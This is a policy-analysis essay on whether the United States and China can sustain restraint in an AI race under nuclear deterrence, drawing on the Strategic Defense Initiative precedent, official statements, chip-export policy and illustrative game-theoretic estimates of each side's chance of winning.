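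A government could also prepare to launch faster. Missiles fired from submarines on low paths could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, according to Pimpale, leaving the target little time to confirm an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a frightened government could give more people the authority to launch, or install a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. A weaker state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. Goldstein and Salib consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

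They also question how much the loser of an AI race would lose. If nuclear deterrence survives, the leader might win proxy wars and push its rival out of distant regions, but it would not dare invade the rival's territory. In the worked example, a government that expects to keep most of what it values faces only a small fall from *w*₁ to *w*₂, so it has little reason to attack. It would have much more reason if it also expected to lose its missiles.

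Catching up in AI would do more than extra missiles to remove China's motive for an attack. Chinese companies are only months behind, so Beijing can reasonably hope to catch up. Export controls on chips and other policies meant to lengthen the American lead weaken that hope. They may leave China less able to win, but they also make its leaders expect a steeper decline. Whether that makes an attack more likely depends on how decisive they think the American lead would be.

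The last option is a treaty that limits satellites, interceptors or the computing power each side uses for military research. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign one, since only the laggard would gain, and he says arms control has worked only when the burdens were similar for both sides. But the leader has more reason to sign than he allows. An attack by the laggard can do the leader great harm even if it fails to save the laggard, and so can an accidental launch by a rival that has put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. The leader may also be unsure that it will stay ahead, or fear losing control of its own systems. A leader confident of quick success might still ignore these reasons.

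### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had to decide how to respond to a rival that seemed to be trying to escape nuclear retaliation. President Reagan announced on March 23, 1983 that the United States would look for ways to destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", was to include weapons in space. Even an imperfect system might have stopped the few Soviet warheads that survived an American first strike.

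Soviet leaders feared this. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs their response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry. The Soviet government at once accused the United States of trying to deny it the ability to retaliate. The United States was also modernizing its nuclear forces and preparing to put missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Moscow saw all this as a coordinated attempt to overturn the strategic balance.

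Soviet scientists were less worried. A government commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that the United States would probably not have even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers had worked on similar weapons for years with mixed results, which gave the commission some basis for its doubts.

The commission's findings did not prevent a Soviet program. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research into missile defense and space weapons, so that by 1995 it would be ready to build its own system if necessary. Podvig finds that the defense industry had used the American program to win support for its own projects, many of them older than SDI. Soviet political leaders who worried that missile defenses would be destabilizing had no alternative plan to offer. Fear of falling behind can therefore start a race even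 when a government's own experts doubt the danger.

The Soviet response changed after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. There the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the leadership in Moscow asked for ways to defeat an American defense instead of copying it. Engineers proposed missiles with shorter engine burns, heat-absorbing coatings, and bodies that rotate so that a laser can't heat one spot for long. They also studied weapons to attack the American satellites, and missiles with many second stages, which would give the defense far more targets early in flight.

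Most of these ideas used proven technology and cost relatively little. The government approved the program in mid-1987, and Podvig thinks it gave the leadership the confidence to negotiate. Work on the space laser stopped by September. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that a treaty include limits on SDI, and in December the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,800 missiles and the United States about 850, so arms control does not require both sides to give up similar amounts.

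The case also gives Pimpale some support. Reagan refused to trade away the technology in which the United States led, and the treaty that followed covered older weapons instead. Americans who worked on SDI tend to credit it with more influence than Podvig does. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, believes it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. But Podvig finds no sign in his documents that the Soviet Union ever considered giving up missiles in return for limits on SDI, and he concludes that the program made agreement harder.

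The ABM Treaty survived the dispute, and the United States never deployed the defenses Reagan had imagined. The United States left the treaty in 2002, long after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet Union had planned its countermeasures in case the United States withdrew or talks on nuclear cuts failed. One idea from the late 1980s was a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to evade defenses. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its response to new American missile defense plans.

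Soviet leaders had several advantages that a country behind in AI might lack. Their scientists expected to have some 15 years before the new weapons worked, and could discuss the technology with American colleagues. They could still retaliate with their existing missiles. Engineers knew roughly what a defense would have to do, so they could plan against it. A government that expected to be defenseless in two years against a weapon nobody could describe would have much less reason to wait.

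## What American leaders appear to believe

American officials do not publish estimates of *q*, the chance that a country could win lasting control by breaking restraint. Outsiders have to infer what they believe from their statements, their spending and the choices that required sacrifices.

Choices that require American leaders to give up something they value are the most useful evidence of what they believe. Statements are the weakest evidence because officials make them to persuade an audience. A Treasury secretary who tells voters that America must win the AI race may expect a final winner, or he may want voters to stop opposing data centers. Spending is only slightly better evidence, since a government would spend heavily in a long rivalry as well as in a short race. Even Golden Dome, a missile defense system that could help a country escape retaliation, would appeal to a government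 that feared only North Korean missiles.

A statement or action is strong evidence that American leaders expect the AI race to have a decisive end only if it would make little sense otherwise. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that leaders in Washington expect such an end within a few years, and then the president promises to win. If leaders who expect a decisive end would make that promise 90% of the time, and leaders who expect a long contest would make it 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to about 33%. Now suppose the government sells its rival valuable hardware, which leaders who expect a decisive end would do 10% of the time and those who expect a long contest 40% of the time. The estimate falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one action that fits poorly with a belief can outweigh many speeches that fit it.

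### Two White House documents

The administration set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025). The plan's three signatories, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser, wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a foreword, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

Although this sounds like belief in a finish line, the signatories described a more ordinary prize. They expected whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They also compared the contest to the space race, which the United States won in 1969 without gaining control over the Soviet Union, which kept its missiles.

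Several of their recommendations were based on the assumption that rivals would stay close. They treated the risks in American models as a preview of "what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". They wanted American companies to release open-weight models, which Chinese laboratories could use too. They thought slow adoption by large organizations was holding AI back more than a shortage of good models, and proposed speeding up private companies rather than building a government project. Other recommendations would make sense whether or not rivals stayed close, such as gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects and building data centers that could withstand the most capable state hackers.

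The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, came closer to the question of outgrowing a rival in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026. The title refers to industrial countries pulling ahead of the rest of the world after the Industrial Revolution. The council asked whether AI might cause a second divergence.

They collected forecasts that AI would raise output by anywhere from 1% to more than 45%. Goldman Sachs expected a 7% gain over ten years. Over the same period, the highest range for the United States from AI that only partly replaces human workers was 20 to 45%. By the shares used earlier, American output is about 1.25 times China's. If the United States gained 45% and China gained nothing, the ratio would rise to about 1.8. Even after that large change, China would still be a great power able to retaliate.

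The council cited a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% a year if AI can do every human task. If the United States grew that fast for ten years while China grew at 4%, American output would end up about 35 times China's. The council called this possibility important but put AGI "outside the scope" of its analysis.

A government preparing to outgrow China would need to study AGI, which its economists left out. The omission is only moderate evidence that the government was not preparing to do this, because the economists said they were concentrating on what they could measure today, and other officials may have studied AGI in secret.

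The council's comparison of countries is also mixed. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, though the council also cited an estimate that China's public sector would spend $56 billion in 2025. It put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 74%, based on data that cover only a small part of the total. Yet it called the gap between countries' best models "relatively small", so the president's economists knew that a large lead in money and chips had produced a much smaller lead in models.

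### The president in September 2026

In September 2026 three company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called for slower development of the most advanced models. Trump rejected the idea. According to El Balad's Arabic report *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*, he called the warnings of danger to humanity a "hoax" and said the United States must press on to stay ahead of China. Axios reported that he thought a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he said on September 26 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed three days later never to "stifle" AI.

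A president might refuse to slow down because he believes AI will give the winner a decisive advantage, because he thinks being ahead is worth something every year, or because he thinks AI is not very dangerous. Trump's word "hoax" suggests the last of these. Someone who thinks the warnings are a hoax may also doubt that AI will become powerful enough to disarm a nuclear state.

That would not make restraint safe. In Abraham and colleagues' model, *c*, the shared harm from hurrying, is part of what deters a breach. In the earlier example in which the runner-up did fairly well, a breach gained 5.75 points and lost 7, and *c* made up 5 of those 7. If a president believes *c* is zero, the loss he expects falls to 2 and restraint fails, although his view of the prize hasn't changed. A leader who doubts the danger can therefore abandon restraint without expecting to win for good.

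### The Treasury secretary

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes himself as one of the main people responsible for AI policy, and he has spoken about America's lead in AI more often than most officials. In May, during a summit in Beijing, he said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A Chinese report on the speech adds that he ranked this risk above safety and unemployment (Guancha 2026, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*).

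On September 8, Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that America's defense budget would not protect the country. At the same event he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

Of the public statements by senior officials in these sources, Bessent's comes closest to describing a last period, but he was talking about a Chinese victory, not an American one. Taken literally, his words suggest that he puts a very low value on coming second (*B* in Abraham and colleagues' model). A low *B* gives a country a reason to hurry even if it doubts that it could win permanently itself. Bloomberg's reporters thought the remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centers near their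 homes.

He sounds different when he talks about diplomacy. On November 10 he described competing with China while managing shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit in Shenzhen later that month, he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use, according to Al Bayan's Arabic report *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر*.

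Bessent also told Axios that Chinese models with 80 or 90% of American capability might spread around the world without safeguards. That fear makes sense only if China stays close behind. Yet according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, he had earlier dismissed a suggestion that China was rapidly catching up and praised Anthropic's Mythos model as a step that would keep America ahead.

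His most consistent argument is that a lead makes China willing to negotiate. A country with a decisive advantage would not need to negotiate, so the argument fits a lead that must be renewed every year.

### Officials who expected no sudden win

Some officials have doubted a sudden win more directly. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and another signatory of the Action Plan, wrote on X that people had been wrong to predict a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all the others far behind. He argued that the best models from different companies were instead performing at similar levels.

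Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who worked with Sacks, described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". Tokens are the small units of text or data that a model processes, so he was describing market share. Werbach (2025) quotes him in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* and writes that President Biden's officials saw a race that America could lead but not necessarily win, while Trump's officials think America can and should win it.

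Werbach takes the Trump view to mean that only the endpoint matters. Krishnan's aim of market share gives some reason to doubt that reading, because a company can win back share it has lost. An American lead in market share could last for decades without removing China's ability to respond to a breach.

Both advisers spoke in 2025, before the models that alarmed Amodei and the others. The administration has since adopted "superintelligence" as its preferred word for AI. That may show a change of belief, but politicians also choose words because they sound impressive.

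### What the government sells and what it withholds

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the American government would take a quarter of the revenue. Guancha calls this a rare exemption from strict controls on advanced chips. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that it protected national security because Nvidia's newer chips stayed off limits. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had given another reason for selling China a weaker chip, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

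The government's income from the sales is tiny compared with the value of lasting control over China. Sales of $10 billion would bring the government $2.5 billion. If a president valued control over China at $100 trillion, about a year of world output, that income would justify reducing the chance of winning by only one in 40,000. A president who believed in such a prize would allow the sales only if he thought the chips would hardly help China, or that selling them would hold China back. Lutnick argues that sales would hold China back, because Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. But such dependence takes years to build and would do little good in a race that was about to end.

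| Policy | If leaders expect the race to end soon | If they expect a long contest |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing H200 sales | Hard to explain, since each chip helps the rival in the final years | Earns money and keeps Chinese developers on American hardware |
| Banning sales of newer chips | Expected | Expected |
| Encouraging open-weight models | Hard to explain, since it helps the rival catch up | Wins users and sets standards |
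| Exporting American AI to allies | Useful only if it pays off before the end | Central to the strategy |
| Controlling parts for chip-making machines | Too slow to matter much | Expected |

Bans on exporting the best chips are weaker evidence than they seem that American leaders believe the AI race has a finish line. The Action Plan justifies them on the grounds that computing power brings both "economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", which a government would want to deny a rival whether or not the race had an end. Even the proposed controls on parts for chip-making machines seem designed for more than a short race, because a rival needs years to turn such parts into chips. Secrecy would be stronger evidence, but the Action Plan asks for secure sites for military and intelligence work and leaves companies free to publish their models.

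H200 sales are also ambiguous evidence. Nvidia lobbied for them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, according to The Straits Times. Trump may have allowed the sales because of the company's influence or as part of a trade bargain, whatever he believed about AI. If leaders who expected an early end would give way to such pressure 20% of the time rather than 10%, the sales would lower the observer's estimate from 30% to about 18% instead of 10%.

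### Agencies, Congress and companies

The security agencies have focused on theft. On September 8 the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models, potentially "with Chinese government awareness". Their statement shows concern that theft is eroding the American lead, but not whether they think that lead could become permanent. Any classified estimates they hold might differ from their public statements.

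Members of Congress have been more hostile to chip sales than the president. In June, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Mast has sponsored a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and Banks has sponsored one that would make chipmakers serve American buyers first. These bills are better evidence of what they believe than the slogan is, because they would reduce an American company's sales. But the bills, like the existing controls, would also make sense in a long contest.

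Company heads speak most openly about gaining a lasting lead in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". This process is the most likely to make a lead permanent. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that democracies might turn even a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help to improve AI.

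Even so, in September Amodei asked for more time instead of a faster race. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally, and he committed Anthropic to the first of these unilaterally. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which they can use as time for safety. This suggests he thinks leads matter, but is unsure that America is about to win for good or that winning would be safe. He seems to think that coming second would be very bad and that hurrying could be disastrous for everyone, so he wants restraint but fears being the only one to practice it.

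He also has commercial interests. Rules that slow the whole industry would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and controls on China hurt its competitors. His decision to let in outside evaluators without waiting for others is therefore better evidence of his beliefs than the essay, though it is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would be.

### Whose belief would decide

American restraint on AI depends on different people at different stages. Companies build the systems, so a company head could start a breach by training a dangerous model quickly or in secret, perhaps before anyone in government knew. They might do so just to beat an American competitor, even if they did not believe in a decisive advantage over China.

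The administration has left much of this choice to the companies. In September Trump favored self-regulation and outside auditors under a nonbinding agreement. Bessent told Axios that executives who want slower development should slow down on their own. Congress could require restraint, but it usually acts too slowly to stop or start a particular project.

A company cannot turn its lead into control over China without the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and only the president can order them to try. He can also stop a company, help it or take over its work. His belief about the chance of winning therefore matters most for a deliberate bid, while the beliefs of company heads matter most for an early breach that he might later exploit. His advisers' estimates would matter a great deal at that point, since he is unlikely to work out *q* himself.

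The evidence best supports the view that American leaders expect a long contest in which falling behind would be very dangerous. They want to stay ahead, they export with future market share in mind, and they keep negotiating with a rival they expect to remain strong. If this is right, fear of a Chinese lead and doubt about the shared danger threaten American restraint more, for now, than belief in a decisive advantage does.

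The rival view is that Trump and Bessent mean what they say about winning, and that the H200 sales were an exception made because of Nvidia and the trade talks. Some evidence supports this. The administration talks about superintelligence, has refused to slow down, and treats a Chinese victory as the end of American security. Secret planning for a decisive bid would also leave little public trace. But open-weight models and the export program count against this view, as do the H200 sales.

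An abrupt end to chip sales would be evidence that American leaders believe the AI race has a finish line, if officials justified it by saying little time was left. A government takeover of a leading laboratory, an order to stop releasing open-weight models, or a secret program to find submarines with the newest models would also be evidence. The strongest sign would be a leaked or published official forecast that named a year for a decisive lead. Sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China, or a binding limit that the United States accepted while it was still ahead, would make that belief much less plausible.

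## What Chinese leaders appear to believe

There is much less evidence about Beijing's beliefs than about Washington's. Chinese officials rarely give interviews about AI, no legislator openly sponsors bills against government policy, and the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, meets in private. The fullest public account of President Xi Jinping's views on AI is the state news agency's summary of a study session in April 2025. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Xi Jinping's readout after an AI "study session"*, called it "one of precious few utterances" from him on the subject. Officials write such summaries partly to tell the bureaucracy what to do, so the summaries are better evidence of Xi's instructions than of what he expects AI to become. Nobody outside the leadership can say how likely he thinks a decisive advantage is.

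### Xi on winning and control

Xi told the Politburo how China could "win superiority in the field of AI", according to a translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Werbach quotes the phrase as "take the lead and win advantages", and the newsletter Sinocism has "seize the initiative and gain the advantage". Superiority means being ahead of a rival, while a country can keep gaining advantages for decades. Xi does not speak of a final victory in any of these versions. He also told officials to "face disparities head-on" and to master high-end chips and basic software, so he was speaking as the leader of the country that was behind.

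In the same speech Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI write in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system. Trump has called warnings like Xi's a hoax, so Xi at least claims to see more than Trump does of the shared danger that can make restraint worthwhile.

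It is less clear what Xi means by control. He used the Chinese word for "controllable" once for AI that stays safe and reliable, and once for chips and software that do not depend on foreigners. The Chinese word for "safe" can also mean "secure". Wagner and Zhou add that Chinese rules have so far dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias. When Xi asks for controllable AI, he may be thinking of censorship or American suppliers as much as of a system that escapes its makers.

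Xi's diplomatic language is clearer. In November 2024 he and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. When they met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked Trump to help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put this in a written statement. Neither leader wants a machine to start a war, so they give up little by making these promises, which are weak evidence that Xi would accept limits on more valuable work.

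### Plans measured in adoption

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. These headline targets concern the use of AI, and none is about having the world's best model.

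In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan (DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026)). Most concern spreading AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. A commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), still called the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies were doing so well. The planners also promised to manage AI's risks throughout a system's life, but the only concrete dangers they named were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches (AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026)).

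Foreign attention to the *15th Five-Year Plan* has mostly focused on one clause, in which the planners call for research on AI agents and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term for "general AI" can mean either AGI or AI with general uses. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) treats the clause as the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in a DigiChina forum that the government left the term out of its 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, and infers that officials see AGI as a long-term goal.

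### The case that Beijing sees no finish line

Most of these specialists think Beijing treats AI as a technology to spread through the economy, in a competition with no end point. The independent researcher Kristy Loke argues in the DigiChina forum on Xi's speech that China expects to win through adoption, not by reaching AGI first. After ChatGPT appeared, she says, the government improved access to data and computing power instead of giving key resources to a few chosen AGI companies. Helen Toner, of the Georgetown center that translated the speech, found no mention of AGI, superintelligence or even large language models in the official summary. The professor who lectured the Politburo that day specialized in computer vision, which is not the field behind the recent advances.

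Chinese scholars describe the policy in similar terms. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) collected several of their essays in June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China sees AGI as a basic capability to build into the whole economy, not as a "singular technological end-point", while American policy treats it as the ultimate goal. He also claims that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the five-year plan unless he reads its phrase as "general-purpose AI".

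These essays are useful but not independent evidence. CISS does research for Chinese ministries, and it published this volume in English after Trump and Xi had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, so the contributors had good reason to make China sound calm.

Beijing's conduct on chips is better evidence because it involves a sacrifice. Officials push companies to use Chinese chips, although Nvidia's are better. In the forum on the five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity bills of some data centers that use Chinese processors. If Xi expected the race to end in two or three years, slower chips would hurt China when it mattered most, but in a contest lasting decades, independence from American suppliers could be worth the delay.

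One weakness of this reading is that a government that expected a short race might also avoid Nvidia if it thought Washington would cut off supplies halfway through. Beijing has also given up less than its rules suggest, because Chinese companies have kept some access to the best chips by renting them abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that overseas rental would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

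Xi's speech and both plans also came before April 2026, when American companies announced models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. Xi's public language has changed little since. On November 18, 2026, he was still presenting AI as a source of economic growth, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. He may say something different in private.

### Evidence that Beijing wants more than adoption

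Chorzempa thinks the Chinese and American plans have more in common than people usually assume. Chinese planners write of "fierce international competition" and borrow military phrases about storming fortified positions. Like the White House, they also call for speed in one field after another.

Several of their projects would also help a country that wanted the most powerful AI for its own sake. They want "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, they ordered feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, and they plan to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as part of their brain science work. The clusters would be the strongest sign of such an aim, because the main reason to put that many chips together is to train very large models. The other two are weaker evidence, because the unconventional measures also cover machine tools and advanced materials,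 and the brain project is on a short list that also includes treatments for brain disease.

Chinese spending on chips suggests the same thing but, like American spending, would also make sense in a long contest. In May 2024 the government set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds combined.

Secrecy would be stronger evidence that Chinese leaders believe in a decisive AI advantage. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials reportedly worried that travelers might give away secrets, or that the United States might detain them to use in bargaining, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at American request in 2018. Officials could have either worry without believing that a lead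 in AI would be decisive. The best Chinese laboratories also still give their models away, which is hard to reconcile with guarding a decisive lead. Chorzempa notes that the planners left companies free to stop doing so. An order to stop would be a much clearer sign that leaders hold this belief.

Military writers describe AI as a way to fight faster. According to Janes, the defense publisher, the five-year plan gives priority to what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls "intelligentised" warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Elsa Kania reported in her 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* that some PLA thinkers expect combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. The title refers to the pace of battle, not permanent control over a rival. Xi has set the PLA distant targets of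 basic modernization by 2035 and a world-class force by mid-century.

The Chinese government seems to be keeping the option of AGI open without betting on it. Xi may think AGI is possible but distant. Or he may think it is close, and that adopting AI widely and making its own chips is the quickest way for a country short of computing power to reach it. The first explanation fits more of the evidence, particularly China's freely available models.

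### What Beijing may think Washington wants

Chinese restraint also depends on what Beijing thinks the United States is trying to do. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, described a growing sense among Chinese leaders that Washington intends to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. He thinks they probably see falling behind as an existential threat. If he is right, Xi could doubt that anyone will gain a lasting advantage and still conclude that the Americans will abandon restraint to pursue one.

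Triolo is an American reporting an impression, and the Chinese scholars are more guarded. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, complains that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates policy discussions in Washington, and warns that treating every advance as zero-sum makes cooperation on safety politically difficult. Qi Haotian of Peking University comes closer to the fear Triolo describes. He writes in Xiao and colleagues' volume that better reconnaissance could let the stronger side find and strike the weaker side's nuclear forces, so that removing its ability to retaliate becomes "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. Qi does not name the weaker side, but China has far fewer warheads than the United States. He recommends that both governments promise not to use nuclear weapons first, as China already does.

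American chip controls probably worry Beijing more than American speeches. On November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and required licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. It said the rule concerned "American super intelligence technology". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called this "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than anything except perhaps Taiwan.

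Some Chinese critics attribute the controls to American domestic politics rather than a grand strategy. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blames a hasty rule on domestic political pressure and power struggles between American departments, though he still calls the policy "technological containment". A Chinese leader who agreed with him would expect more controls, but not necessarily an attempt to disarm China.

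### What the nuclear build-up may show

China's nuclear force has grown quickly. The Pentagon estimated it at just over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 a few years later. In 2021, researchers found some 300 new missile silos in satellite images. Building them was expensive, so we may learn something about what Xi fears from China's reasons for doing it.

One possible reason is fear that the United States could destroy most Chinese missiles and intercept the rest. Beijing has objected to American missile defenses for decades. In 2016 and 2017 it put economic pressure on South Korea for hosting an American battery whose radar, Chinese officials said, could see into China. When Trump presented his plans for Golden Dome in May 2025, China's foreign ministry said it was gravely concerned and warned that the system would upset the strategic balance.

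The build-up has other possible explanations, and they have different implications for AI:

| Possible motive | Reason to believe it | What it would imply about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the second strike | Long record of objecting to American missile defenses | Xi takes a disarming strike seriously and is insuring against it |
| Keeping the United States out of a war over Taiwan | A larger force makes American nuclear threats less credible | Little |
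| Gaining political weight | Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Xi expects a larger arsenal to make Washington accept China's rise | Little, unless he hopes AI will do the same |
| Modernizing a small, old force | China now has the money and the industry to do it | Little |

The same silo can serve all of these motives. China was already building the silos by 2021, before ChatGPT and four years before Golden Dome, so neither can have started the build-up. Fear of AI may still have become a reason to continue it. Fear of better American sensors and missile defenses, which predate the current wave of AI, could have been a motive from the start.

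If China is building up its nuclear forces in large part to secure a second strike, the build-up should make restraint on AI easier to sustain, because it lowers the chance that an American bid for a decisive advantage could succeed. But American officials can't be sure of the motive either, and those who see preparation for a war over Taiwan may respond with more missile defenses, which would confirm Chinese fears.

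### Close enough to catch up

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in remarks reported by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on AI. *Before parity*, in China Books Review, makes the stronger claim that no credible conversation about control will be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It cites the precedent of the Soviet Union, which rejected American plans for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it had no bomb, and agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly equal.

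Suppose Washington now offers limits that would keep China in second place and would be worth two points a year to Beijing. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, signing is worth 20 points in total. If Beijing refuses, the two sides race for three years, during which Beijing gets one point a year, and then negotiate. After that, China gets three points a year if it has caught up and 1.5 if it hasn't. Refusing is the better choice if Beijing puts its chance of catching up above about 58%. A first offer worth 2.3 points a year would raise that threshold to about 86%.

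China's interest in a limit could depend on its design. A freeze on development today would preserve the American lead. A ceiling set slightly above the best American model would stop the United States first and give China several months to catch up. Beijing should therefore prefer a ceiling, and Washington may refuse one for the same reason.

In this example, a longer lag makes China more willing to sign, because it lowers its chance of catching up. This supports the November chip rule. But *Before parity* predicts that Beijing's incentive for sabotage will grow as China falls further behind. Xi has so far kept talking. Three days after Washington issued the rule, he met Trump in Shenzhen and asked again for cooperation on AI, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

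## Which combinations of belief give restraint an end date

Neither government has published an estimate of its chance of winning, *q*. We can still work out what a consistent doubter and a consistent believer would conclude, and how much each one's beliefs would have to change before they changed course.

### Multiplying the links

The values in this table are illustrative. Each one assumes that the links above it have already held.

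| Link | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the defector builds AI that could disarm or outgrow its rival | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Duration: the lead lasts long enough | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Conversion: the lead turns into political control | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No response in time | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Winning chance (*q*) | about 0.02 | about 0.41 |

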